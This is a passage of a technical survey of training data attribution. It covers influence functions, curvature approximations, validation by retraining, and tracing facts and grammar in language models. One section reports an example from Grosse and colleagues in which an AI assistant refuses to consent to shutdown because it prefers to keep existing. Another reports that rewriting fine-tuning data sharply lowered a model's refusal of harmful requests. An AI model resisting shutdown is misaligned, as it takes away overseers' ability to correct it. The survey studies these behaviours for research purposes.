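The approximation that takes the least compute ignores curvature and scores each training example by qᵀg, the dot product of the query gradient q and the example's gradient g, or by their cosine similarity. This is equivalent to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, so steep and flat directions count equally. It requires only a single model-wide gradient pass.

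The Bayesian influence function keeps the curvature but avoids inverting it. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, replace the single set of trained parameters with a probability distribution concentrated around it, in which parameters with a lower training loss are more likely. Giving an example slightly more weight shifts the distribution, and the average query loss changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance of the two losses. Removing the example therefore has an estimated effect of

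influence score = covariance of the example's loss and the query's loss

In practice, a program takes noisy training steps near the trained parameters, records both losses at many points, and computes their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. If both losses were linear near the trained parameters and the training loss were quadratic, the covariance would be exactly qᵀH⁻¹g.

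In the three-point regression from the previous section, the classical score of the third point was 0.328. The covariance is 0.420 if the probability of each θ is proportional to exp(−L), where L is the total training loss. The extra 0.092 comes from the curvature of the two individual losses, which the classical formula ignores. The method works even when the Hessian has no inverse, but sampling requires evaluating every example's loss many times. Kreer and colleagues say the method is currently limited to models of about 3 billion parameters and datasets of 50 million tokens, and that how to choose the sampling settings is an open problem.

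### Whether better curvature gives better scores

Neural networks break several assumptions of the classical derivation, so a more accurate Hessian may not give more accurate influence scores. Researchers usually test these scores with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They train many new models, each on a random subset of the data, often half. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to predict the new model's result on a query. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual results.

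In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. They trained about 5,000 models for each setting on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix with layers treated separately, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

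They also measured how much each simplification between the Hessian and K-FAC contributed to the total loss of accuracy. The results below come from a network with eight layers of 16 units. The error in the inverse is how far the approximate inverse is from undoing multiplication by the true Hessian.

| Simplification | Share of added error in the inverse, 10 epochs | Share of lost LDS, 10 epochs | Share of added error in the inverse, 1,000 epochs | Share of lost LDS, 1,000 epochs |
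|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Treating layers separately | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Factorising each layer (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% (a small gain) | 51% | 9% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

A simplification can add little error to the inverse and still make the influence scores less accurate. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for most of the lost LDS after 10 epochs but very little after 1,000, when the model fitted its training data closely. Developers stop training language models well before that point, so the Gauss-Newton step might substantially lower LDS for them too. The evidence for this is weak, however, because it comes from a tiny network trained on digit images, and nobody can compute the full Hessian of a large language model to check.

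Wang, Nguyen and colleagues improved the inverse without changing the matrix. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it with LiSSA-style steps, using the EK-FAC curvatures to rescale each step so that flat directions don't converge so much more slowly than the others. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. For a ResNet-9 image classifier, ASTRA reached an LDS of 0.6 when they averaged scores over several trained models, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. The gap was unusually large because EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers. In most of the other settings, which included a fine-tuned GPT-2, ASTRA also did better, but by less.

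When they then computed scores using only directions above a given curvature, leaving out the flat directions, the LDS fell considerably. Hu and colleagues' theory, in which a projection can safely lose flat directions, concerns how well a projection reproduces the damped score. ASTRA's test concerns how well the score predicts retraining, so both results can hold. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on small image models, projected scores matched the unprojected ones most closely under heavy damping, but an intermediate amount gave the best LDS.

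Li and colleagues provide the clearest comparison for language models, testing several methods on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. With projected gradients of the same size, plain dot products had an LDS of 0.058, TrackStar 0.262 and LoGra 0.312, so most of LoGra's accuracy came from its curvature term. EK-FAC without projection had the highest LDS, 0.394, but took 20 hours to answer 487 queries, compared with three and a half minutes for LoGra. LoRIF reached 0.343 with slightly less storage than LoGra. When both methods stored much less, LoRIF matched LoGra's LDS of 0.137 with 4.1 GiB of stored gradients instead of 35.9 GiB.

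Retraining on many subsets takes too much compute for larger models, so Li and colleagues instead trained them for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. On Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the probability rose 0.39% with the examples LoRIF chose and 0.18% with those LoGra chose, and LoRIF used less storage. The search covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, not the pretraining text. This test measures the effect of training on an example again, which may differ from the effect of having trained on it long ago.

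The eigenvalue correction mattered much less in pretraining experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues. They tested whether the ten highest-scoring sentences for a query about a grammatical construction contained that construction. For a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, an average of 56.1% did with EK-FAC and 55.9% with K-FAC. The two methods also ranked sentences almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97. They left the correction out of their main experiments because they judged that the gain didn't justify another pass over the data. Using curvature still helped in general. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

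This result contradicts Hong and colleagues less directly than it might seem, because the two studies tested different tasks. Sindlinger and colleagues looked for sentences with a given construction, while Hong and colleagues predicted the outcome of retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues also damped the curvature and scaled gradients to unit length, while Hong and colleagues used no damping. Damping brings the multipliers for different curvatures closer together, so an eigenvalue correction changes less.

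A poor estimate of curvature can give worse results than ignoring curvature altogether. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared methods for finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000 in the training data of a model with a billion parameters. Each method was scored by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random ranking would give about 0.007. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, scored 0.631, while DataInf, which uses a quick formula for the inverse Hessian of a small set of added parameters, scored 0.152. The two methods were nearly equal on a test of tracing facts.

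The choice of method also affects which examples a researcher sees. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared raw, unit-length, optimiser-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients on seven fine-tuned language models, alongside methods that use no gradients. Methods of the same kind represented the documents in similar ways, but their rankings of the training data agreed only moderately.

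Open libraries have some of these choices built in. Kronfluence computes scores with K-FAC or EK-FAC, while Bergson, which Sindlinger and colleagues used, supports projected gradients with several kinds of curvature. All the methods in the table below use a single set of trained parameters, so they do not account for the order of the data.

| Method | What must be stored | Passes over the data | Largest model in the studies above |
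|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, or ASTRA | One model-sized vector per query; ASTRA also needs the EK-FAC matrices | Hundreds or thousands of batches per query, then one pass to score | GPT-2 (ASTRA) |
| Arnoldi iteration | The leading directions, each as large as the model | Repeated Hessian products, then one pass to score | 300 million parameters |
| K-FAC | Two matrices per layer | One to fit, one per batch of queries | GPT-2 medium |
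| EK-FAC | The eigenvectors of both matrices and one number per weight | Two to fit, one per batch of queries | 52 billion parameters |
| LoGra, TrackStar | A projected gradient per example and a curvature matrix per layer | One, reused for every query | 70 billion parameters (LoGra) |
| LoRIF | A column and a row per example and layer, and the leading curvature directions | One, reused for every query | 70 billion parameters |
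| Gradient similarity | A projected gradient per example | One, reused for every query | 7 billion parameters |
| Bayesian influence function | Each example's loss at every sampled point | One per sampled point | About 3 billion parameters |

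## Checking influence scores against retraining

Researchers check influence scores by retraining the model without a sample of examples, or whole groups of them, and comparing the results with the predictions. Comparing attribution methods with one another can't replace this, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. Schoenegger and Roth also found little agreement between methods that use different kinds of information, such as gradients and overlapping words.

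### How the tests work

The most direct test is single-example retraining. The researcher computes influence scores for a query, picks some training examples, and retrains the model without each one in turn. The correlation between the scores and the changes in the query's loss measures the method's accuracy. If all the examples come from the top of the ranking, as in some of Koh and Liang's tests, the researcher will miss influential examples that the method scored too low.

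*TRAK* (2023) introduced the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which tests many examples at once by retraining on random subsets of the data. A subset with a higher total influence score should give a lower loss on the query. The LDS is the correlation between the predicted and measured losses across subsets, usually averaged over many queries. Hong and colleagues trained several models per subset and averaged their results to reduce noise from random seeds.

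The three-point regression from earlier is small enough to show every step. For the query at x = 2 with the value 4, the scores of the three points are −0.066, −0.262 and +0.328, and the full model's loss is 0.255. There are three subsets of two points:

| Points kept | Total score | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (3, 6) | +0.262 | −0.007 | 0.020 |
| (2, 2) and (3, 6) | +0.066 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
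| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | −0.328 | 0.583 | 2.000 |

The predicted losses are in the correct order, so the LDS is 1, the maximum. But one predicted loss is negative, which is impossible, and another is less than a third of the true value. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a rank correlation ignores such errors in magnitude.

In a third test, often called a brittleness test, researchers remove the highest-scoring examples for a query all at once, retrain the model, and measure how much its output changes. They repeat this with the same number of randomly chosen examples for comparison.

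| Test | Models to train | Weak result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-example retraining | One per example tested, times the number of seeds | Correlation near 0 |
| LDS | One per subset, times the number of seeds; the same models serve every query and method | LDS near 0 |
| Removing the top-scored examples | One per query, method and number removed, plus the random comparisons | The output changes no more than after random removal |

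To compute the LDS, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports training 100 models from scratch, or 64 for image generators, each on half the data. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) describes all three tests as needing too much computation for routine choices such as how much damping to use. This is why most of the evidence below comes from small models.

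### Failures in larger networks

Koh and Liang's high correlations came from models with a few thousand parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested larger networks and found that the accuracy of influence scores varied with depth, width, regularisation and the choice of query.

The first experiments used measurements of iris flowers and a network small enough to compute its exact Hessian, so no errors could come from approximating the inverse. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the Spearman correlation between the influence scores and the retraining results was 0.97, compared with 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Making it deeper also lowered the correlation, while the largest curvature of the loss rose.

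In a convolutional network like Koh and Liang's, the Spearman correlation between influence scores and retraining results for the 100 top-ranked training images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries. The match was much worse for images near the 30th percentile of the scores.

The next table gives Spearman correlations for larger image classifiers, which Basu and colleagues trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The networks are listed roughly from smallest to deepest.

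| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet18 did better without it. Each number comes from 40 training images and the single highest-loss query, so small differences between cells mean little, but the decline from the smallest network to the largest is clearer.

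The worst results came from ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images. For two random queries, Basu and colleagues removed each of the 50 top-scored images in turn and continued training for two epochs. All the correlations were below 0.15. When they continued training for two epochs without removing anything, the loss on one of the queries fell by 0.679. Extra training alone could therefore change the loss more than removing one image out of 1.2 million would, so even a perfect score would have correlated poorly with these results. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the fragility unresolved and re-examined how the scores were validated.

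### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found the source of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining results in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They started with retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence formula.

| Source of the gap | Change |
|---|---|
| Warm start | Training starts from the finished model's parameters instead of the original random ones |
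| Proximity | The loss gains a penalty for moving away from those parameters, which has the same effect as damping |
| Non-convergence | The model's existing predictions replace the training targets, so the model doesn't simply go on learning from the other examples |
| Linearisation | A straight-line approximation replaces the training |
| Solver | LiSSA's approximate answer replaces the exact solution |

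For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time, ran every stage for each deletion, and measured how much the network's outputs changed from one stage to the next. The models ranged from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer trained on text. In logistic regression, all the gaps were small. In the neural networks, warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of the mismatch, while the linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. Non-convergence contributed the most for the transformer. Training of large language models also stops before convergence, so their influence scores may differ from retraining results for the same reason.

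After the first three changes, the retrained model is what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θˢ for the finished model's parameters, whether or not training had converged. Up to a constant factor, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − ℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The term Dᵢ, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the finished model's prediction. With squared error, it is half the squared distance between the two. With the usual loss for language models, minimizing it is like training on the finished model's own probabilities instead of the actual next tokens. Every Dᵢ is zero at θˢ, so the finished model counts as fully trained by construction. The term −ℓ(θ) raises the loss on the example of interest, and the last term keeps the parameters close to θˢ. Approximating this problem around θˢ gives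 a parameter change of (G + λI)⁻¹g, which is the damped influence formula with the Gauss-Newton matrix G.

Influence functions estimate how the query's loss would change if the finished model were made worse on one example, while its other predictions and its parameters changed as little as possible. In five networks trained on digits, the scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 to 0.99 with this change, as measured by the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), but only −0.08 to 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch.

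Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions aren't inherently fragile, and that the PBRF is good enough for purposes such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for measuring the effect an example had during training. The earlier one-parameter model saw the value 3 at the first and last steps. Skipping the first copy would have lowered the final parameter by 0.033, and skipping the last would have lowered it by 0.209. Without damping, the PBRF gives a drop of 0.089 for either copy. The influence estimate of 0.085 is accurate by that standard, but the PBRF doesn't take into account when the model saw the example.

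Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between a network's depth and any of the gaps. They also found that the linearisation error fell as networks became wider. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so a setting that makes scores match the PBRF better can make them match real retraining less well.

### Seed noise and averages over runs

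Averaging over several runs reduces seed noise, but it may take a great many. Suppose a researcher trains R models without each example and averages their results. If s is the spread of the true effects across examples and n is the spread between runs that differ only in their seed, the correlation for a perfect method will be about

s / √(s² + n²/R)

With s = 0.01 and n = 0.1, a single run per example gives a correlation of 0.10. Reaching 0.90 would take about 430 runs per example.

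This problem is much smaller for subset tests. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 examples, their effects add up, and each subset contains half of them. The effects of different subsets then have a spread of about 0.5, fifty times that of single examples. With one run per subset, a perfect method would get a correlation of 0.98. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) accounts for the remaining noise by defining the LDS using each subset's expected result over all the randomness in training, and derives corrections for estimating it from noisy runs.

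*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) builds this randomness into the definition of influence. A dataset and training procedure define a distribution of possible models, and each training run draws one. Distributional attribution predicts how that distribution changes when an example is removed from the dataset. Its simplest form is mean influence, the change in a model's average output over many runs. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the LDS already tests mean influence.

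Even with a fixed seed, removing one example can shift every later example to a different place in the batches, and small differences early in training can grow until the model ends up in a completely different region of parameter space. Banaei and colleagues avoided the shift by replacing chunks instead of removing them.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that single-example retraining is "not broken, just noisy". In their test, predicted and actual effects were almost uncorrelated in individual runs but strongly correlated when averaged over many seeds. They made the predictions by unrolling, which computes an example's effect by differentiating through the training steps.

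They also derived influence functions from unrolling without assuming that the loss is convex. Let r be the estimated change in the current parameters from removing an example. Averaged over random batches, each training step changes r in proportion to

g − H r

Here g is the example's gradient and H is the Hessian of the total loss, both at the current parameters. The g term appears because the example keeps appearing in new batches, and −H r describes how the rest of training changes the existing effect. The two terms cancel when r = H⁻¹g, which is the classical formula.

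The proof requires learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace and training that settles at a local minimum, among other technical conditions, though the loss may have many minima. In directions where the loss is flat, r can also contain a part that depends on the history of the run, which the formula leaves out. This part hardly mattered in a small regression on concrete strength, where the predictions of unrolling and influence functions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. A second proof doesn't depend on the training path. It assumes that the final parameters follow a probability distribution concentrated at the lowest points of the loss, and shows that shifting each model by its influence estimate is then close to the best way to imitate the distribution that training without the example would give.

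The unrolling proof doesn't fit a language model trained on each document once. The proof assumes that training draws every batch at random from the whole dataset, so each example recurs and training keeps renewing its effect. With a single pass, a document contributes its gradient only once, and later steps can only shrink its effect in some directions and enlarge it in directions of negative curvature.

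Mean influence can also obscure the effect of seeing a document early in training. If the order of the data varies between runs, the mean combines runs in which the model saw the document early with runs in which it saw it late. To measure the effect of an early position, a researcher would have to keep the document at the same early point in every run and vary the other random choices.

Averaging is still useful. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that they had scored as harmful to an image classifier, then retrained it. Accuracy improved more when they chose the images using average scores from ten models than when they chose them separately for each seed. But the mean can miss part of an example's effect. In a toy regression, removing one point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary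 much more between runs.

These results suggest a different explanation for the failures than Bae and colleagues do. If noise is the main problem, averaging over enough runs should make the scores and the retraining results agree. But some of the gap should remain, however many runs are averaged, if influence functions estimate a quantity other than the one retraining measures. Both explanations can be true, and how much each matters probably depends on the model and how long it trained.

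### Removing groups

Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples as a more reliable test for large models, because removing a group has a larger effect than removing one example. But the influence formula's assumptions hold less well for larger changes. As Bae and colleagues removed more examples from a digit classifier, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. These results are consistent with the underestimates that Koh and colleagues found for groups in logistic regression.

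Adding up scores also ignores interactions between examples. Suppose a model learns a fact if its training data includes either of two articles that report it. Removing only one article changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, and its score should be zero too. Removing both prevents the model from learning the fact, but a method that adds single-example effects predicts no change, even if each of those effects is exactly right. A zero effect from removing one document therefore doesn't show that removing everything on its subject would have no effect, which matters for an early document whose content appears again later.

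Retraining without each group of interest is the direct test, but the compute required adds up quickly. *GUDA*, a method for image generators, approximates this test by briefly training the finished model further to imitate the group's absence. This takes much less compute, but like a warm start, it begins from parameters that the group has already shaped.

### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how removing training data affects diffusion models, without using influence scores. These models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They found that the more images a model had trained on, the less any single one affected its output, and called this attribution decay.

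Retraining without each image in turn would have taken far too much computation, so Dai and Gifford built models from separate components, an idea they had already described in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). Each component trains independently on part of the data, and the full model averages the components' predictions. Four components, for example, form six pairs, so up to six images can each be assigned to a different pair. To remove an image, they drop the two components that trained on it. No other image was assigned to exactly the same pair, so every other image still has at least one component left. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of components, and 20 components allow 184,756 different groups of ten.

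Removing an image means dropping every component trained on it. The remaining components are unchanged, so there is no seed noise from retraining. In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, one of the researchers calls this the first exact method for deleting data efficiently on a large scale. But it isn't quite the same as ordinary retraining, because dropping components also reduces the weight of the other images they were trained on.

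For each generated image, Dai and Gifford removed each unit of training data in turn and generated the image again from the same random noise. A unit could be one image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. They call the largest resulting change in the generated image the counterfactual radius. They trained 24 models on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public datasets, and the average radius fell roughly as a power of the dataset's size. The power law explained 85% of the variation when they measured change pixel by pixel and 59% when they used a measure of the image's meaning.

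Removing all of an artist's work also often changed little. For one image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest training image was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. When retrained without any of Jones's paintings, the model generated almost the same image. But in a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing Robert Campin's works changed an image substantially. The evidence is broader for people than for artists, since six of the models used people as units and only two used artists.

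Several checks support the main result. Dai and Gifford retrained ordinary diffusion models from scratch on 256 and 1,024 digits, leaving out each digit in turn, which took 1,282 models. The radius again fell as the dataset grew, and it also fell when they trained on every image the same number of times. A bigger dataset makes each image a smaller share of the whole, so in another check they divided the data into 96 units and always removed one. The radius still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. With digits in pure black and white, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical whichever unit they removed.

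Dai and Gifford suggest that large datasets contain the same useful features many times, so other images make up for a missing one. If so, removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute. The same decay should also appear in other kinds of model, including language models, though they didn't test any. They conclude that attribution to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible in current commercial image generators. That conclusion extrapolates from about 160,000 images to around a billion, and it describes typical outputs, whereas commercial models sometimes produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of about one in a million.

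Dai and Gifford found this "decay" by comparing models trained on different amounts of data, not by comparing examples seen early and late in the same run. Their work shows that an example's true effect can be very small, but it doesn't show that early examples lose their effect faster than late ones.

### Deleting and rewriting

Changing what an example teaches can have a much larger effect than deleting it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in four open language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

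Researchers studied fine-tuning, in which a model trains on instructions paired with sample responses. They focused on whether the model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC influence scores, they selected two sets of examples, each 2.5% of the fine-tuning data: those that should most encourage this behaviour and those that should most discourage it. They then retrained the models after deleting a set, doubling its weight, or keeping its instructions but rewriting its responses. They kept the data in the same order across runs and made the same changes to random examples for comparison.

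Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Rewriting the responses as refusals made the models refuse more often, and rewriting them as answers made the models refuse less often. Both effects were larger than those Luo and colleagues got by rewriting random examples. Rewriting examples that had encouraged the behaviour often caused a large early change that faded during fine-tuning, while the effect of rewriting examples that had discouraged it could keep growing.

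Tests of whether OLMo 2 7B refuses harmful requests showed a similar contrast. On the HarmBench benchmark, the original model's safety score was 0.841. Deleting the examples that should most encourage refusal changed it only to 0.825, and deleting random examples gave 0.806. Rewriting the selected examples to discourage refusal lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. On another set of harmful requests, the choice of examples mattered less, as the same rewriting lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334 for selected examples and 0.346 for random ones.

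Rewriting a training example changes its gradient, so it can't test the accuracy of an influence score computed for the original. But it shows that a small effect from deleting an example is a poor predictor of how much the model would change if that example were rewritten with different content.

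## Reading the most influential examples for a language model

To find out what a large language model learned from, researchers usually score a sample of its training texts and read the ones with the highest scores. This list is easy to over-interpret because it depends on the scoring formula and the sample, and it doesn't show how much the model would change without those texts.

### Themes and shared words

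The best-known lists of influential examples come from Grosse and colleagues, who in 2023 searched part of the pretraining text of several models. In one query, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses because it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, all top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the query but had a similar theme. In one, a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and in another, a man struggles to survive in a desert. Larger models also had more abstract matches for queries about programming and mathematics, and for queries testing whether learning carried over between languages.

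A few passages scored far above the rest, but the total influence was spread over a great many passages. Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of texts. It also means the top ten passages account for only a small part of what shaped an output.

The scores were surprisingly sensitive to word order. A passage had much influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If the prompt names a country and the answer is its capital, for example, a passage that names the capital before the country would score close to zero. The models may learn little from such passages, or the scores may fail to measure what they learn. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response function, not against retraining, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

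The most influential examples for the shutdown reply suggest that the assistant was imitating stories about characters who want to live, but here too, Grosse and colleagues did not test this by training a model without such stories. They also computed the influence scores on a pretrained model, whereas the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant.

### Passages that state a fact

Facts allow a stricter check, because a passage either states the fact or doesn't. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages (about 160 billion tokens), going through them twice. They then ranked all the passages for each of 5,415 factual prompts, such as one asking which country Carleton College is in.

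The researchers compared TrackStar with two search methods that don't use the trained model: BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, and Gecko, which finds texts with similar meanings. For each method, they checked whether the top ten passages included one that stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of those passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

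| Method | Prompts with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times the effect of training on keyword search's. In a separate search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences the dataset listed as stating the fact had less effect than the sentences TrackStar chose (0.52% against 0.90%). The one-step test probably favours gradient methods somewhat, because they also estimate how the finished model responds to a small update.

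Many of the influential passages supported an answer without stating it. For facts with 100 to 1,000 mentions in the training text, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and another 40% contained at least part of one of its names. Chang and colleagues suggest that partial matches make the model more likely to give a particular answer in general, such as "English" when a question asks for a language. For a question about one man's native language, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam. A few passages were noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

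Passages stating the fact were less common at the top of the list for the most frequent facts, those with at least 10,000 mentions. This may be partly because some of these prompts were badly formed. Chang and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the model learns very common facts early in training, so the passages stating them have small gradients by the end. If so, a document could help teach the model a fact and still be missing from the list because the model now predicts the document so well.

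In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) estimated the influence of documents totalling 2.5 billion pretraining tokens on two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The influential documents for one factual question were mostly different from those for another. For reasoning questions, which were simple mathematical problems, a document often had a similar influence on many problems of the same type, and the top documents often demonstrated a method using formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models solve these problems by generalising from worked procedures rather than by retrieving answers.

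However, their lists for factual questions were incomplete. Sindlinger and colleagues report that documents supporting the fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. Some of the missing documents may have been outside the sample of 2.5 billion tokens.

### A controlled test of what the scores find

None of these studies trained a model without the texts that seemed relevant, so they couldn't confirm that the model had learned the behaviour from them. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test that does this in three steps:

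1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and split the training text into sentences with the property and sentences without it.
2. Train one model on everything and another only on the sentences without the property. Keep the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Score a sample of about five million sentences for those queries, and check whether the highest-scoring ones have the property.

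They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text from Common Corpus. For grammar, each query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The subtraction cancels influence unrelated to the difference between the two.

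Removing a construction from the training data usually removed the model's ability to handle it. In the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, fell from 86% to 54% (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy on the word order of questions ("Which girls ran?" and not "Which ran girls?") fell from 58.7% to 44.5%. The exception was a construction with "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". Models trained without it still did better than chance, perhaps because the filter missed some examples.

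Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the 5.6-billion-token model and another trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text, which gave 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. They removed every sentence that contained both names, and every sentence that contained only one if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions. This lowered accuracy by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, which left 52 and 261 facts for the test. Filtering sometimes helped the model. With Warsaw gone from the training text, for example, a model might correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital because Warsaw no longer competed with it.

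The next table shows the best results for the models trained on the most text.

| Property | Top ten sentences that had it | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Word order of questions | Up to 51% | K-FAC | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" | Up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
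| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

"Himself" was easy for keyword search because the two sentences in each pair differ only in that word. The amount of training text made little difference for most constructions, but for "himself" the scores recovered many more relevant sentences in the models trained on less text.

The subtraction also mattered in some cases. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for facts, questions and "there", but not for "himself" or words such as "anymore". Outside a test like this, a researcher often can't do the subtraction, because they have only the model's output and no incorrect version to compare it with.

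Most of the sentences that lacked the target construction were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the relation was often looser. In the K-FAC lists for the Wikipedia model, 19% of the top sentences contained both names from the fact and 66% contained only one. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to their scaling of gradients to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

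They trained only one seed at each size, so some of the differences may be noise. In the grammar tests, they removed only sentences with the construction, so those results don't show whether the related sentences helped the model.

### Removing the related sentences

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the effect of the related sentences directly. They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used EK-FAC to score every training sentence by its influence on the models' preference for correct grammar. They then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) that did not contain the phenomenon itself and retrained the models. Each new model had the same starting parameters and data order as the original.

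For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. For all 15 phenomena and all five models, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that keyword search ranked highest lowered accuracy less.

Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. Many of the sentences shared part of the phenomenon's structure. For example, one influential sentence for a test on reflexives with complicated subjects was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive but a simple subject.

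Sentences containing the phenomenon itself made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences overall. For the five phenomena with enough of these direct examples, Dai and colleagues also removed a random 60,000 of them, which did less damage than removing the related sentences. This doesn't show that a model learns more from a typical related sentence than from a direct example, because they had chosen the related sentences for their high scores and many direct examples stayed in the training data.

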